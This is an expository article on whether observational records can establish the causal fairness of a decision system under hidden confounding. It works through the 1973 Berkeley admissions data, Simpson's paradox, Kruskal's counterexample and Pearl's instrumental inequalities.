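# Whether Observational Data Can Establish the Causal Fairness of a Decision System When Confounding Is Hidden

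## What causal fairness means and what decision records contain

Causal fairness is a family of standards that judge a decision by what caused it. Under one widely used standard, a decision system (the person, committee or algorithm that turns information about a case into a decision) is fair if a protected attribute such as sex or race has no direct effect on what it decides. Anyone checking a real system against that standard usually has only records of past decisions. These records are observational data, meaning that nobody changed an applicant's sex or sent an applicant to a different department to see what would happen.

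The textbook case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973, when the university decided on 12,763 applicants to 101 departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) uses three variables for each applicant: sex (S, coded as binary for mathematical simplicity, with 0 for men and 1 for women), the department applied to (D), and the decision (A, 1 for admitted and 0 for rejected). None of these measures how well prepared an applicant was, which could have influenced both where they applied and whether they were admitted. Without a measure of preparation, it is far from obvious that the three variables can show whether committees discriminated against applicants because of their sex.

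### A model of admissions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each recorded variable, that give how the variable comes about from its causes and from unrecorded factors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop the approach. For Berkeley, Bhadane and colleagues use three equations:

Sex: S = f_S(U_S)

Department: D = f_D(S, U, U_D)

Decision: A = f_A(S, D, U, U_A)

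The equations describe how to produce one applicant from four U terms drawn at random, independently of each other. The first equation turns U_S into a sex. The second takes that sex, U and U_D, and returns a department. The third takes the sex, the department, U and the fourth U term, and returns a decision. The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so changing the department does not change the applicant's sex. The functions can have any shape.

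U_D and U_A are noise terms that each enter only one equation. U_D might be a friend's advice about where to apply, and U_A might be a committee's mood on the day. U is the hidden confounder, an unrecorded trait that enters both equations because it influences both the department and the decision. It could be preparation or, as Bhadane and colleagues suggest, technical skills specific to a department.

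A causal graph shows the same structure without the details of the functions. It has a node for each recorded variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Berkeley graph has arrows from S to D, from D to A and from S to A, and a double-headed arrow between D and A that marks the hidden confounder. Department is a mediator because sex influences it and it influences the decision.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. Some follow from chronology, since an applicant's sex precedes the choice of department, which precedes the decision. Others are more open to dispute: that sex has no hidden common cause with department or with the decision, and that nothing about an applicant affected whether he or she appears in the records. Any conclusion that relies on the model depends on these assumptions.

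### Why the direct effect

In this graph, sex can affect the decision indirectly, through the applicant's choice of department, or directly, when a committee treats a woman's application differently from that of a man with the same preparation who applied to the same department.

Discrimination law is one reason for singling out the direct route. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001), nobody in a hiring dispute litigates the effect of sex on qualifications or of qualifications on hiring, but the defendant has to show that sex did not directly influence the hiring decision. Pearl relies on a 1996 US appeals court ruling, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Philosophers have a similar idea of direct discrimination. In *Modeling Discrimination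 with Causal Abstraction* (2025), direct discrimination requires that someone is treated worse than others and that her race caused this.

Defining fairness as the absence of a direct effect matches the law only loosely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, also forbids practices in which sex was one motivating factor among several. Sex can be a motive without changing any decision, in which case it has no direct effect on the decisions.

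People disagree about the route through department choice. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), judge it acceptable if the choice was under the applicant's control, whatever cultural background lay behind it. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), call such a mediator a "resolving variable", meaning one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Silvia Chiappa also treated the department route as acceptable in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). She altered the Berkeley data to add a direct path that put women at a disadvantage, then built a predictor that disregarded this path but not the one through department choice.

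Two years later, Chiappa and Luca Oneto considered the opposite case in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). If women apply to some departments at lower rates because society discourages them, openly or not, then the indirect route is also unfair, and a measure of unfairness ought to count both the direct and indirect routes. A university might also discourage women itself, through its advertising or its reputation for how it treats them.

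More admissions data would not settle this, because the choice of permissible paths depends on substantive and normative judgments (Suk, 2026, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*), and whatever shaped applicants' preferences happened before they applied. Both camps condemn the direct effect, but a system without one may still be objectionable because of what happens along the indirect path.

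Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, that sex and department choice are not separate things and so cannot be cause and effect. They argue that the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. They compare this to asking what effect being Catholic has when belief in the pope's authority is held constant, which makes little sense because that belief is part of Catholicism.

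The objection is stronger for some parts of the model than for others. If S is only the entry the committee reads on the form, it is easy to imagine changing it while keeping the department fixed. But that entry doesn't affect which department an applicant chooses, so the arrow from S to D requires S to mean something broader. The equations use S for both meanings, which is a weakness, though a smaller one for a study of the direct effect than for an attempt to measure the indirect effect.

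### Observing, intervening and imagining

Three different questions about the history department show what is at stake in moving from records to causes.

- **Observing:** of the women who applied to history, what share got in? In symbols this is P(A = 1 | S = 1, D = history), and anyone with the records can count it.
- **Intervening:** if every applicant had to apply to history and every form gave the applicant's sex as female, what share would get in? The notation is P(A = 1 | do(S = 1), do(D = history)), where "do" means replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations as they were.
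- **Asking a counterfactual:** would this particular woman, whom history rejected, have got in had her form said "male"? The records hold one of her two outcomes and can never hold the other.

A structural causal model answers observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the counterfactuals determine the results of every intervention, and that observation is the intervention that changes nothing. But Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes this result as its background. Pearl's rule, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*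 (2018), is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Assumptions can supply some of that information, so the conclusions depend heavily on which arrows one omits from the causal graph.

### Definitions of fairness

**Graphical fairness** is the simplest to state. The graph has no arrow from S to A, so sex drops out of the third equation:

A = f_A(D, U, U_A)

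**Interventional fairness** concerns admission rates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe the thought experiment: make everyone apply to mathematics, have everyone report their sex as male, and note the admission rate; then do it again with everyone reporting female. The difference between the two rates is the controlled direct effect (CDE) of sex in mathematics. For any department d,

CDE(d) = P(A = 1 | do(S = 1), do(D = d)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = 0), do(D = d))

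Interventional fairness holds if CDE(d) = 0 for every department, not just on average. The natural direct effect, another of Pearl's measures, changes only applicants' sex and leaves them in the departments they would have chosen anyway. Because it averages over departments, a department that favors men can cancel out one that favors women.

**The counterfactual notion of no direct effect** is about individuals. Write A(s, d) for the decision an applicant would receive with sex set to s and department set to d, all of that person's unrecorded factors staying as they are. Statisticians call such a quantity a potential outcome. The requirement is that

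P( A(0, d) = A(1, d) ) = 1 for every d

so that changing the sex changes nobody's decision, in any department.

The counterfactual notion is stricter than equal rates under intervention, as an example from Bhadane and colleagues shows. In it, two departments toss a fair coin for every applicant. One admits men on heads and women on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each department admits half the men and half the women, however sexes and departments are reassigned, so the controlled direct effect is zero. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had his or her sex been different. The example therefore satisfies interventional fairness but violates both graphical fairness and the counterfactual notion, which in this family of models always hold or fail together.

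The name is easily confused with the "counterfactual fairness" of Kusner and colleagues. Their definition also compares a person's actual decision with the one they would have received had they belonged to a different group, but it includes all the effects of that change, including any on department choice, so it counts both routes. In their supplement, they give a path-dependent variant for cases like Berkeley, where one might want to excuse the route through departments.

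Two further notions involve no causes at all. Demographic parity asks for equal admission rates overall:

P(A = 1 | S = 0) = P(A = 1 | S = 1)

A university with perfectly even-handed committees can fail this, because women and men may apply in different proportions to departments that differ in how many they admit. The obvious repair, and the comparison that the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues made in 1975, is to ask for equal rates within each department:

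P(A = 1 | S = 0, D = d) = P(A = 1 | S = 1, D = d)

Equal admission rates within departments closely resemble a controlled direct effect of zero, but they involve no "do", meaning no intervention that sets the department. They compare the women who chose history with the men who chose history, whereas the controlled direct effect compares the admission rates the same people would have as women and as men if all of them were sent to history.

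### From models to records

Each causal notion of fairness divides the possible models into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Berkeley was fair under a given notion if the true model satisfies it. Nobody observes the model directly. It generates an observational distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of sex, department and decision in an endless stream of applicants. With 101 departments, there are 404 combinations. Real records are a finite sample from this distribution and so contain sampling error, but the harder problem remains even if one knows all 404 probabilities exactly.

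Every model produces exactly one observational distribution, but many models can produce the same one. If the coin-tossing departments replaced their rules with one that ignores sex and admits everybody on heads, their records would look the same. Even an experiment on admission rates could not distinguish the two systems. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that in the Berkeley case, a model in which sex affects the decision directly and one in which it acts only through department choice can entail the same joint distribution. Suk writes that fairness measures built from associations cannot uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness "even with unlimited data".

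A causal quantity is identifiable under given assumptions if all models that meet those assumptions and have the same observational distribution also give the same value for that quantity. If U is removed from the Berkeley model, people who applied elsewhere do not differ from history applicants in any unrecorded way that affects the committee's decisions. The admission rate among women who chose history is then the same as the rate that would result if every woman were made to apply there, so the controlled direct effect is identifiable as a difference between observed admission rates.

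Even then, the relevant combinations must occur with probability above zero, a condition called positivity. Bhadane and colleagues give an extreme case in which every applicant is a man and all apply to the same department. The committee could be disposed to treat women quite differently, but no record would show it. Identifying a controlled direct effect this way requires both men and women among the applicants to every department. Weaker versions of the condition require only that both sexes appear among the applicants overall.

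Now suppose U is present again, 30% of women apply to history, and a third of those get in. The records then show history admitting 10% of all women and rejecting 20%, but they contain no history decision for the other 70%. If the women who chose history were unusually well or badly prepared for it, their results are a poor guide to the rest. From these figures alone, the admission rate if every woman were made to apply to history could be anything from 10% to 80%. The controlled direct effect is no longer identifiable, and collecting data on more applicants of the same kind does not help.

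The records can still provide evidence about fairness if it has a testable implication, a condition that the observational distribution must satisfy whenever the system is fair. Equal rates within departments are such a condition when there is no hidden confounder. When there is one, the condition is instead the instrumental inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the system is fair, meaning that the true model belongs to the fair set, and rejects it if the records give strong enough evidence that the condition fails. Rejection is evidence against fairness as long as the model's other assumptions hold. Passing is weaker evidence for fairness, because an unfair model may also produce a distribution that meets the condition. If a fair and an unfair model could both have produced the observational distribution, fairness is undecidable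 from the records.

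## Why equal rates within departments do not prove fairness

For fall 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied, but only about 35% of the 4,321 women. At equal admission rates, they would have admitted about 277 more women. A shortfall that large almost never arises by chance, and in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell tried to find out who was responsible.

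They used "bias" to mean an association between sex and decision that is too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" to mean that the applicant's sex influences the decision although it has no bearing on qualifications. Records alone can establish bias in this sense, but discrimination is a claim about causes.

Departments make most of the admissions decisions, so if bias caused the overall shortfall of 277 women, it should have shown up in individual departments. Bickel and his coauthors wrote that "we ought to find somebody", but they found few departments with a significant shortfall of women. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, by 26 in all, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, by 64 in all. Even these few differences may be partly due to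 chance. The most extreme result against women would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times in a single department, but with 85 departments there is a 6% chance that at least one looks that bad.

### Simpson's paradox at Berkeley

The six largest departments received over a third of all the applications. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give their figures:

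| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Men's overall rate was 15 percentage points higher than women's. But women had the higher rate in four of the six departments, and men led by only three or four points in the other two, C and E.

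The explanation lies in where people applied. Departments A and B admitted almost two thirds of their applicants, and none of the others admitted much more than a third. About half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did. The overall admission rate for each sex is an average of its rates in the departments, weighted by the share of that sex applying to each:

P(A = 1 | S = s) = Σ_d P(A = 1 | S = s, D = d) × P(D = d | S = s)

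The women's average is low because most of its weight falls on departments that reject most applicants. Freedman and colleagues recalculated both averages, weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants, men and women combined. The men's rate came to 39% and the women's to 43%.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses once one splits the data into groups. The same thing happened across the campus. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's admission rate by the number of women who had applied there and added up the results. They got an expected total of 1,433 women admitted, compared with the 1,493 who were. They concluded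 that "the campus as a whole did not engage in discrimination against women applicants". They attributed the overall gap to upbringing and schooling that had steered women toward crowded fields.

That conclusion depends on the researchers' stated assumption that male and female applicants within any discipline do not differ in skill, qualifications, promise or anything else that legitimately counts. Test scores and grades might have provided a check, but the researchers saw enormous practical difficulties in using them. They also conceded that the assumption was false in its broadest form, because women had less preparation in mathematics.

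### What equal rates show when there is no hidden confounder

Suppose for now that U is absent from the Berkeley model. The comparison within departments is then a conditional independence test, which checks whether admission is independent of sex among the applicants to each department. In symbols, the condition is

A ⊥ S | D

Bhadane and colleagues treat this condition as the observational notion of fairness and prove how it relates to the three causal notions.

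Graphical fairness and the counterfactual notion coincide. If sex does not appear in the equation for the decision, changing an applicant's sex cannot change the outcome. Conversely, if changing it never alters anyone's outcome in any department, the equation does not depend on sex. Both notions imply interventional fairness, because an admission rate cannot move unless somebody's decision does. Interventional fairness in turn implies equal observed rates, since without a hidden confounder the observed rates match those under intervention. So the sets of fair models nest:

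graphical = counterfactual ⊂ interventional ⊂ observational

Each ⊂ is strict, meaning that some models satisfy the looser notion but violate the stricter one.

One might expect the stricter notions to call for stricter tests. They do not. All of them have exactly the same testable implication, and the proof is short. Take any observational distribution in which admission is independent of sex within departments. It factors as

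P(S, D, A) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(A | D)

We can generate data from these factors by drawing a sex from P(S), then a department from the distribution for that sex, and then a decision from that department's admission rate. The last step does not depend on sex once the department is drawn, so this procedure is a graphically fair model, and it reproduces the original distribution. Every distribution that passes the observational test could therefore have come from a university that satisfies the strictest notion of fairness, so no other test on the same three variables could do better at telling fair universities from unfair ones.

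So we can test for unfairness without first deciding which notion of fairness is right. If admission rates within some department differ between groups by more than sampling error can explain, the university is unfair under all of them.

Bhadane and colleagues describe the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to reject independence. That fits most of the departments individually, but not all of the pooled results in the original article. Combining the 85 departments' results by a standard method gave a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce such large differences. For a discrepancy as large as the 60 extra women, the probability was 0.3%. Bickel and colleagues took this as significant evidence of bias in favor of women. In the four previous years, the discrepancy never exceeded 25 women and was well within the range of chance. If fairness is taken literally to mean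 no direct effect of sex, an effect that helps women also violates it. So if there was no hidden confounder, the 1973 records are evidence against fairness at Berkeley, although not of discrimination against women.

An average effect can be close to zero even when individual departments treat men and women differently. We can use the table to calculate the natural direct effect for the six largest departments, which leaves applicants in the departments they would have chosen anyway. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, about 30% of the women would have got in, almost exactly the share who did. By this measure, sex had almost no direct effect on women's admissions, even though department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men. Women's higher admission rates in A, B, D and F offset their lower rates in C and E. The conditional independence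 test is applied to each department separately, so a difference in one department cannot cancel a difference in another.

### Passing the test without being fair

Failing the test is conclusive in this model, apart from sampling error, but passing it is not. One of the examples from Bhadane and colleagues is the pair of coin-tossing departments, where the rule is

A = S ⊕ D ⊕ U_A

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", or xor: two equal digits combine to 0 and two different digits to 1. The departments have the numbers 0 and 1, and U_A is a fair coin, with 1 for heads. Working through the cases gives:

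| Department | Coin | If the applicant is a man | If the applicant is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tails | Rejected | Admitted |
| 0 | Heads | Admitted | Rejected |
| 1 | Tails | Admitted | Rejected |
| 1 | Heads | Rejected | Admitted |

Changing the applicant's sex reverses the decision in every row, but heads and tails are equally likely, so men and women have equal rates and the test detects no unfairness.

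The balance looks contrived, and it holds only if the coin is fair. If the coin landed on heads 60% of the time, department 0 would admit 60% of men and 40% of women, and the test would detect the difference. But an office could produce the same balance by sending each file at random to one of two readers, one who admits only men and one who admits only women. Every applicant would have a 50% chance of admission, but once a file was assigned, the applicant's sex would decide the outcome. A woman rejected by the first reader would have a good complaint, but the admission rates would not support it.

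In the other example, the department with only male applicants uses the rule A = S ⊕ U_A. If U_A is 1 for 10% of applicants, the department admits 10% of men but would admit 90% of women if any applied. The condition holds trivially because the records include only one sex, which leaves no second rate to compare. The department still violates interventional fairness and the stricter notions.

Something similar probably happened at Berkeley on a small scale. Bickel and colleagues set aside 16 departments, including any with no women applicants, and the 1973 records contain no information about how those departments would have treated a woman. They called the evidence from departments with only a few women applicants "really worthless".

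Because of such cases, Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is undecidable when the data pass the test. For interventional fairness, this conclusion is too pessimistic if both men and women applied to every department. Their own lemma shows that interventional fairness is then equivalent to equal observed rates. So with enough applicants of both sexes in each department, equal rates would be good evidence that sex made no difference to any department's admission rate. A critic could still raise the case of the two readers, but not that of a department that systematically admits fewer women. All this assumes there is no hidden confounder.

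### Kruskal's objection

William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, challenged that assumption in a letter to Bickel after the article came out. He doubted that any purely observational study could clear Berkeley, though an experiment with fake application forms might. Their exchange appeared in Fairley and Mosteller's *Statistics and Public Policy* (1977), and Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) retell it in *Mediation*, a chapter of *The Book of Why*.

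His counterexample built on an example that Bickel and colleagues had invented to explain Simpson's paradox. It has two departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics admits half of the men and half of the women who apply, and social warfare admits a third of each. Women mostly apply to social warfare, so their overall admission rate is lower than men's, though Bickel and colleagues call both departments "absolutely fair".

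Kruskal imagined two departments that consider only an applicant's sex and state of residence. Both admit all in-state men and all out-of-state women, and reject everybody else. This is blatant discrimination, since every applicant would have received the opposite decision had his or her sex been different. Yet the rule yields exactly the numbers for machismatics and social warfare if the applicants are as follows:

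| Department | In-state men (all admitted) | Out-of-state men (all rejected) | Out-of-state women (all admitted) | In-state women (all rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Social warfare | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 |

Anyone who knows only each applicant's sex, department and decision will find that machismatics admitted half the applicants of each sex and social warfare admitted a third, just as in Bickel's version. The discrimination is visible only when the data also include each applicant's state of residence.

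Bickel replied that conditioning on the department, which makes the decision, differs from conditioning on a criterion it uses, such as residence. He also asked, "What do we mean by bias?" His distinction has some merit, because it makes sense to look at each department separately to find out who discriminated, and nobody would say the same of each state. But it does not answer Kruskal's objection that the men and women within a department may not be comparable.

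Pearl and Mackenzie attribute the disagreement to a concept both men lacked, holding the department constant. Bickel instead conditioned on the department, comparing rates within each one. If the choice of department and the decision have a common cause, this comparison can reverse the conclusion. Pearl calls this mistake the "Mediation Fallacy".

Kruskal thought the problem was "perhaps insoluble". Pearl and Mackenzie consider it solved, since a causal graph shows which variables to control for, in this case both department and residence. That works if the university has recorded residence, but it does not help with a confounder that nobody recorded. Bhadane and colleagues knew of no later discussion of the Berkeley case that had dealt with this possibility.

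A defender of the 1975 analysis could point to one weakness in the residence figures above. About 62% of the women are in-state but only 45% of the men, so sex is correlated with the unrecorded trait among the applicants as a whole, whereas in the Berkeley model sex and U are independent by assumption. But the objection to the analysis does not depend on this correlation.

### A penalty that does not show in the rates

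Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two departments. Half of each sex is well prepared, so preparation is independent of sex. The university's records do not include preparation. Men pick a department at random. Well-prepared women apply to department 1, and the other women apply to department 2.

Department 1 admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of other men. It discriminates against women by taking 20 percentage points off their chances at either level of preparation. Department 2 admits 30% of everybody. The results are:

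| Group | Applicants | Admission rate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, well-prepared men | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Department 1, other men | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Department 1, well-prepared women | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Department 2, men | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Department 2, women | 500 | 30% | 150 |

Department 1 admits 300 of its 500 men and 300 of its 500 women, or 60% of each. Department 2 admits 30% of each. The university passes the conditional independence test exactly. It also satisfies demographic parity, since it admits 45% of each sex overall, and no number of additional records would reveal the penalty.

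If everyone had to apply to department 1, half of the applicants of each sex would be well prepared. The department would admit 60% of the men (the average of 80% for well-prepared men and 40% for the rest) and 40% of the women (the average of 60% and 20%). The controlled direct effect in department 1 is therefore −20 percentage points, even though the observed difference is zero.

Without the penalty, department 1 ignores sex. It admits 80% of its women, all of whom are well prepared, and still 60% of its men. A fair department now appears to favor women by 20 percentage points. So when there is a hidden confounder, the test can pass an unfair university and fail a fair one.

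Men and women are equally well prepared across the university, but the way they sort themselves into departments makes preparation unequal within department 1, where all the women are well prepared and only half of the men are. In the causal graph, department is a collider, meaning that arrows from two other variables, sex and preparation, point into it. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create an association between its causes even if they are unrelated overall. The 1975 analysis relies on the assumption that men and women in the same discipline are equally qualified, which can therefore be false even if the two sexes are equally qualified across the whole applicant pool.

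If the university had recorded preparation, a comparison of department 1's well-prepared applicants would show that it admits 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Kruskal called for this kind of adjustment. Even then, the records would contain no evidence about how department 1 treats less prepared women, because none applied there.

The fair version of department 1 looks a lot like Berkeley's department A, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. Department A may have favored women. Bickel and colleagues thought that in most cases where women did better, committees were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of women in their fields. Or the women who applied may have been unusually well prepared, in which case the committee could have treated them fairly or even held them to a higher standard than the men. The admission rates are compatible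 with all of these explanations.

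## The inequalities a fair system must satisfy despite hidden confounding

A hidden confounder can account for only so much of a gap between men's and women's admission rates. If nearly everyone applies to the same department, too few people apply elsewhere for self-selection to explain a large gap. Pearl (2013; first presented in 1995) turned this idea into an exact condition in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, while working on a different problem, how to tell whether a variable is a valid instrument.

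### Sex as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that affects an outcome only through some treatment and shares no hidden cause with either. *The Categorical Instrumental Variable Model* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment with the Minneapolis police as its example. In 1981 and 1982, officers who responded to domestic violence drew a random recommendation to arrest the suspect, send the suspect away for eight hours or give advice, but they could do something else if they saw fit. They gave advice in 84 of the 108 cases where it was recommended. Officers who ignored a recommendation presumably had reasons, such as how dangerous the suspect seemed, and those reasons may also predict whether the suspect offended again. Because the recommendation was random, it is unrelated to those reasons, and it is a valid instrument as long as it affects reoffending only through what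 the officer does.

Deleting the arrow from sex to admission in the Berkeley graph leaves a graph of this form, with sex in place of the lottery, department in place of the officer's action, and admission in place of reoffending. The hidden confounder affects both department and admission, just as the suspect's dangerousness affects both the officer's action and reoffending. Sex is therefore formally an instrument in a graphically fair university.

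Economists usually assume that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome, because they need this to measure the treatment's effect. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction. At Berkeley it is the claim being tested, since it is the same thing as graphical fairness. The instrument must also share no hidden cause with the treatment or outcome. This holds in Minneapolis because of the lottery, but at Berkeley it is an assumption about applicants.

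The model implies no independence between the recorded variables. A fair department's decisions can depend on sex among its own applicants, as the example with well-prepared women showed. But the model limits how strong that dependence can be, so data can contradict it. For a long time, economists thought that data could not test whether an instrument is valid. Pearl cites a 1994 paper in which Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist call the model untestable even when the instrument is random.

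### Deriving the inequality

Suppose the university is fair, so sex does not appear in the equation for the decision, A = f_A(D, U, U_A). For one department, say history, let A(history) be the decision it would make about each applicant if that person applied there, including those who applied elsewhere. A(history) depends only on U and U_A.

1. Every man who applied to history and got in is a man whom history would admit. History might also admit some of the men who applied elsewhere. So P(history, admitted | men) ≤ P(A(history) = 1 | men).
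2. U and U_A are independent of sex, so history would admit the same share of men as of women. The right-hand side is therefore P(A(history) = 1), the admission rate if everyone were sent to history.
3. By the same reasoning, P(history, rejected | women) ≤ P(A(history) = 0).
4. History would either admit or reject each person, so the two probabilities on the right add up to 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives

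P(history, admitted | men) + P(history, rejected | women) ≤ 1

and swapping the sexes gives

P(history, admitted | women) + P(history, rejected | men) ≤ 1

Each probability is a share of all men or all women at the university, not just of those who applied to history. Every department has two such conditions, so Berkeley's 101 departments have 202. The general form, for any number of groups and possible decisions, is

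max_d Σ_a max_s P(D = d, A = a | S = s) ≤ 1

Using the same A(history) for women and men assumes fairness. If the history department held women to a higher standard, the share of women it would admit could be lower than the share of men, and the two bounds would apply to different quantities.

Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women apply to the same department, which admits 80% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants. Then 72% of all men apply there and are admitted, while 63% of all women apply there and are rejected. The sum, 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, exceeds 1, so this case fails the inequality.

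We can see the failure by imagining that everyone was sent to this department. It would admit at least 72% of men, and at most 82% if it accepted every man who had applied elsewhere. For women, the range is 27% to 37%. A department that ignores sex would admit equal shares of men and women, but these ranges do not overlap. Whatever the hidden traits are, the gap is at least 35 percentage points, which is exactly the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

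Pearl compares the condition to Bell's inequality in quantum physics. Both set a limit on the correlations that hidden common causes can explain.

### When a department can fail

Most departments cannot violate the inequality, regardless of whom they admit. Let m be the share of all men who apply to a department, and w the share of all women who do. Only men who applied can be admitted, so the first probability is at most m. Likewise, the second is at most w. The sum can therefore exceed 1 only if m + w exceeds 1.

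In the model, each applicant chooses one department, so m and w each add up to 1 across the university, for a total of 2. If two departments each had m + w above 1, the total would be more than 2. So at most one department can fail, however many there are and however badly they treat women. None of Berkeley's six largest departments came close to the threshold.

Even above the threshold, the inequality permits large gaps. If the same share p of each sex applies to a department, its admission rates for men and women can differ by up to (1 − p)/p without a violation:

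| Share of each sex that applies | Largest gap in admission rates without a violation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points |
| 90% | 11 points |
| 80% | 25 points |
| 70% | 43 points |
| 60% | 67 points |
| 50% or less | 100 points |

When everyone applies to the same department, nobody can select into or out of it, and the condition requires equal admission rates for men and women. If half of the men and half of the women apply to a department, it could admit every man and reject every woman who applied and still satisfy the condition.

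A department could admit every man who applies and none of the women without considering sex. Suppose half of each sex is well prepared, and the department admits only well-prepared applicants. This result would follow if only the well-prepared men and the badly prepared women applied. It may seem unlikely that men and women would sort themselves in such opposite ways, but the three recorded variables cannot rule it out.

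The threshold can also be explained in terms of individuals. Pearl points out that if m + w exceeds 1, some people must be unresponsive to the instrument. In the failing example, at least 80% of people would have applied to the department whether they were men or women, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, bases a test on such people. A fair department would make the same decision about each of them as a man and as a woman. The people in this group it would admit are at most 27% of the population, because only 27% of women applied and were admitted, and those it would reject are at most 18%, because only 18% of men applied and were rejected. Together they make up at most 45% of the population, which is again 35 points short of the required 80%.

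If m + w is at most 1, there may be nobody who would have chosen the same department as a man and as a woman. The men and women in a department could then be entirely different kinds of people, and we couldn't rule this out from the records.

Miranda's version also works for decisions other than yes or no, such as the size of a loan or the length of a sentence. For each outcome, one takes the smaller of the two groups' rates, and the sum of these rates over all outcomes again limits how many people could have kept the same mediator value under a fair system. The requirement that m + w exceed 1 still applies.

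Merging departments into larger units, such as the sciences and the humanities, can get around the threshold because each unit attracts a larger share of applicants, but it also brings back Simpson's paradox. If women tend to apply to the sciences that are harder to get into, a fair university could violate the inequalities. If all the departments are merged into one, the inequalities reduce to demographic parity.

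### Sharpness

Every fair model satisfies the inequalities. They are sharp if, conversely, every distribution that satisfies them could have come from a fair model. In that case, no other test on the same three variables can do better without further assumptions, just as none can do better than the independence test when there is no hidden confounder.

Bonet (2013; first presented in 2001), in *Instrumentality Tests Revisited*, treated sharpness as a geometry problem. The probabilities P(d, a | s) are the coordinates of a point, and the points that fair models can produce form a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. One can describe a polytope by its corners or by the inequalities that define its faces. The corners are easy to find here, so Bonet used a computer program to derive the inequalities from them. With two groups, two departments and two decisions, the instrumental inequalities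 were sufficient. They were also sufficient with three departments, or with three decisions and two departments.

Bhadane and colleagues proved that every point satisfying the inequalities comes from a fair model when there are two groups, two decisions and any finite number of departments, which covers the Berkeley case. Their proof finds the corners of the polytope that the inequalities define. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so if each corner comes from a fair model, every other point does too.

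At each corner, all men do the same thing and so do all women. For example, all the men might apply to history and get in, while all the women apply to physics and are rejected. A fair university can produce this if history admits everyone and physics admits no one. At other corners, both sexes apply to the same department and receive the same decision, which is also fair. A fair university could produce every pattern of this kind except one, in which everybody applies to history and the department admits all the men and rejects all the women. The inequality excludes this pattern because the sum there is 2.

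Most of the proof shows that there are no other corners. With n departments there are 4n coordinates, so at least 4n independent constraints must hold with equality at a corner. Bhadane and colleagues split the argument into cases by how many of these constraints are instrumental inequalities. Only the case with exactly two produces corners, and these are all of the kinds just described.

One can build a fair model for any other distribution by writing the distribution as a weighted average of corners and letting the hidden confounder U determine which corner's rules apply to each applicant. If U assigns each corner with a probability equal to its weight, the model reproduces the distribution exactly. The fair explanation of the department that admits all its men and none of its women is one such mixture. Half of the people would apply there if they were men and would be admitted, while the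 other half would apply there if they were women and would be rejected.

A stricter test therefore needs an extra assumption, usually monotonicity, which Pearl describes as having no contrarians in the population. In a university with only English and engineering, this could mean that everyone who would choose English as a man would also choose it as a woman. If 40% of men and 60% of women apply to English, and the department admits half of its male applicants and a fifth of its female applicants, the original sum is 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68, well below 1. But a fair department would make the same decision about an applicant whether they were a man or a woman. Under monotonicity, the share of all women who apply to English and get in should therefore be at least as large as the share of all men who do. The department fails this test because the share is 12% for women and 20% for men.

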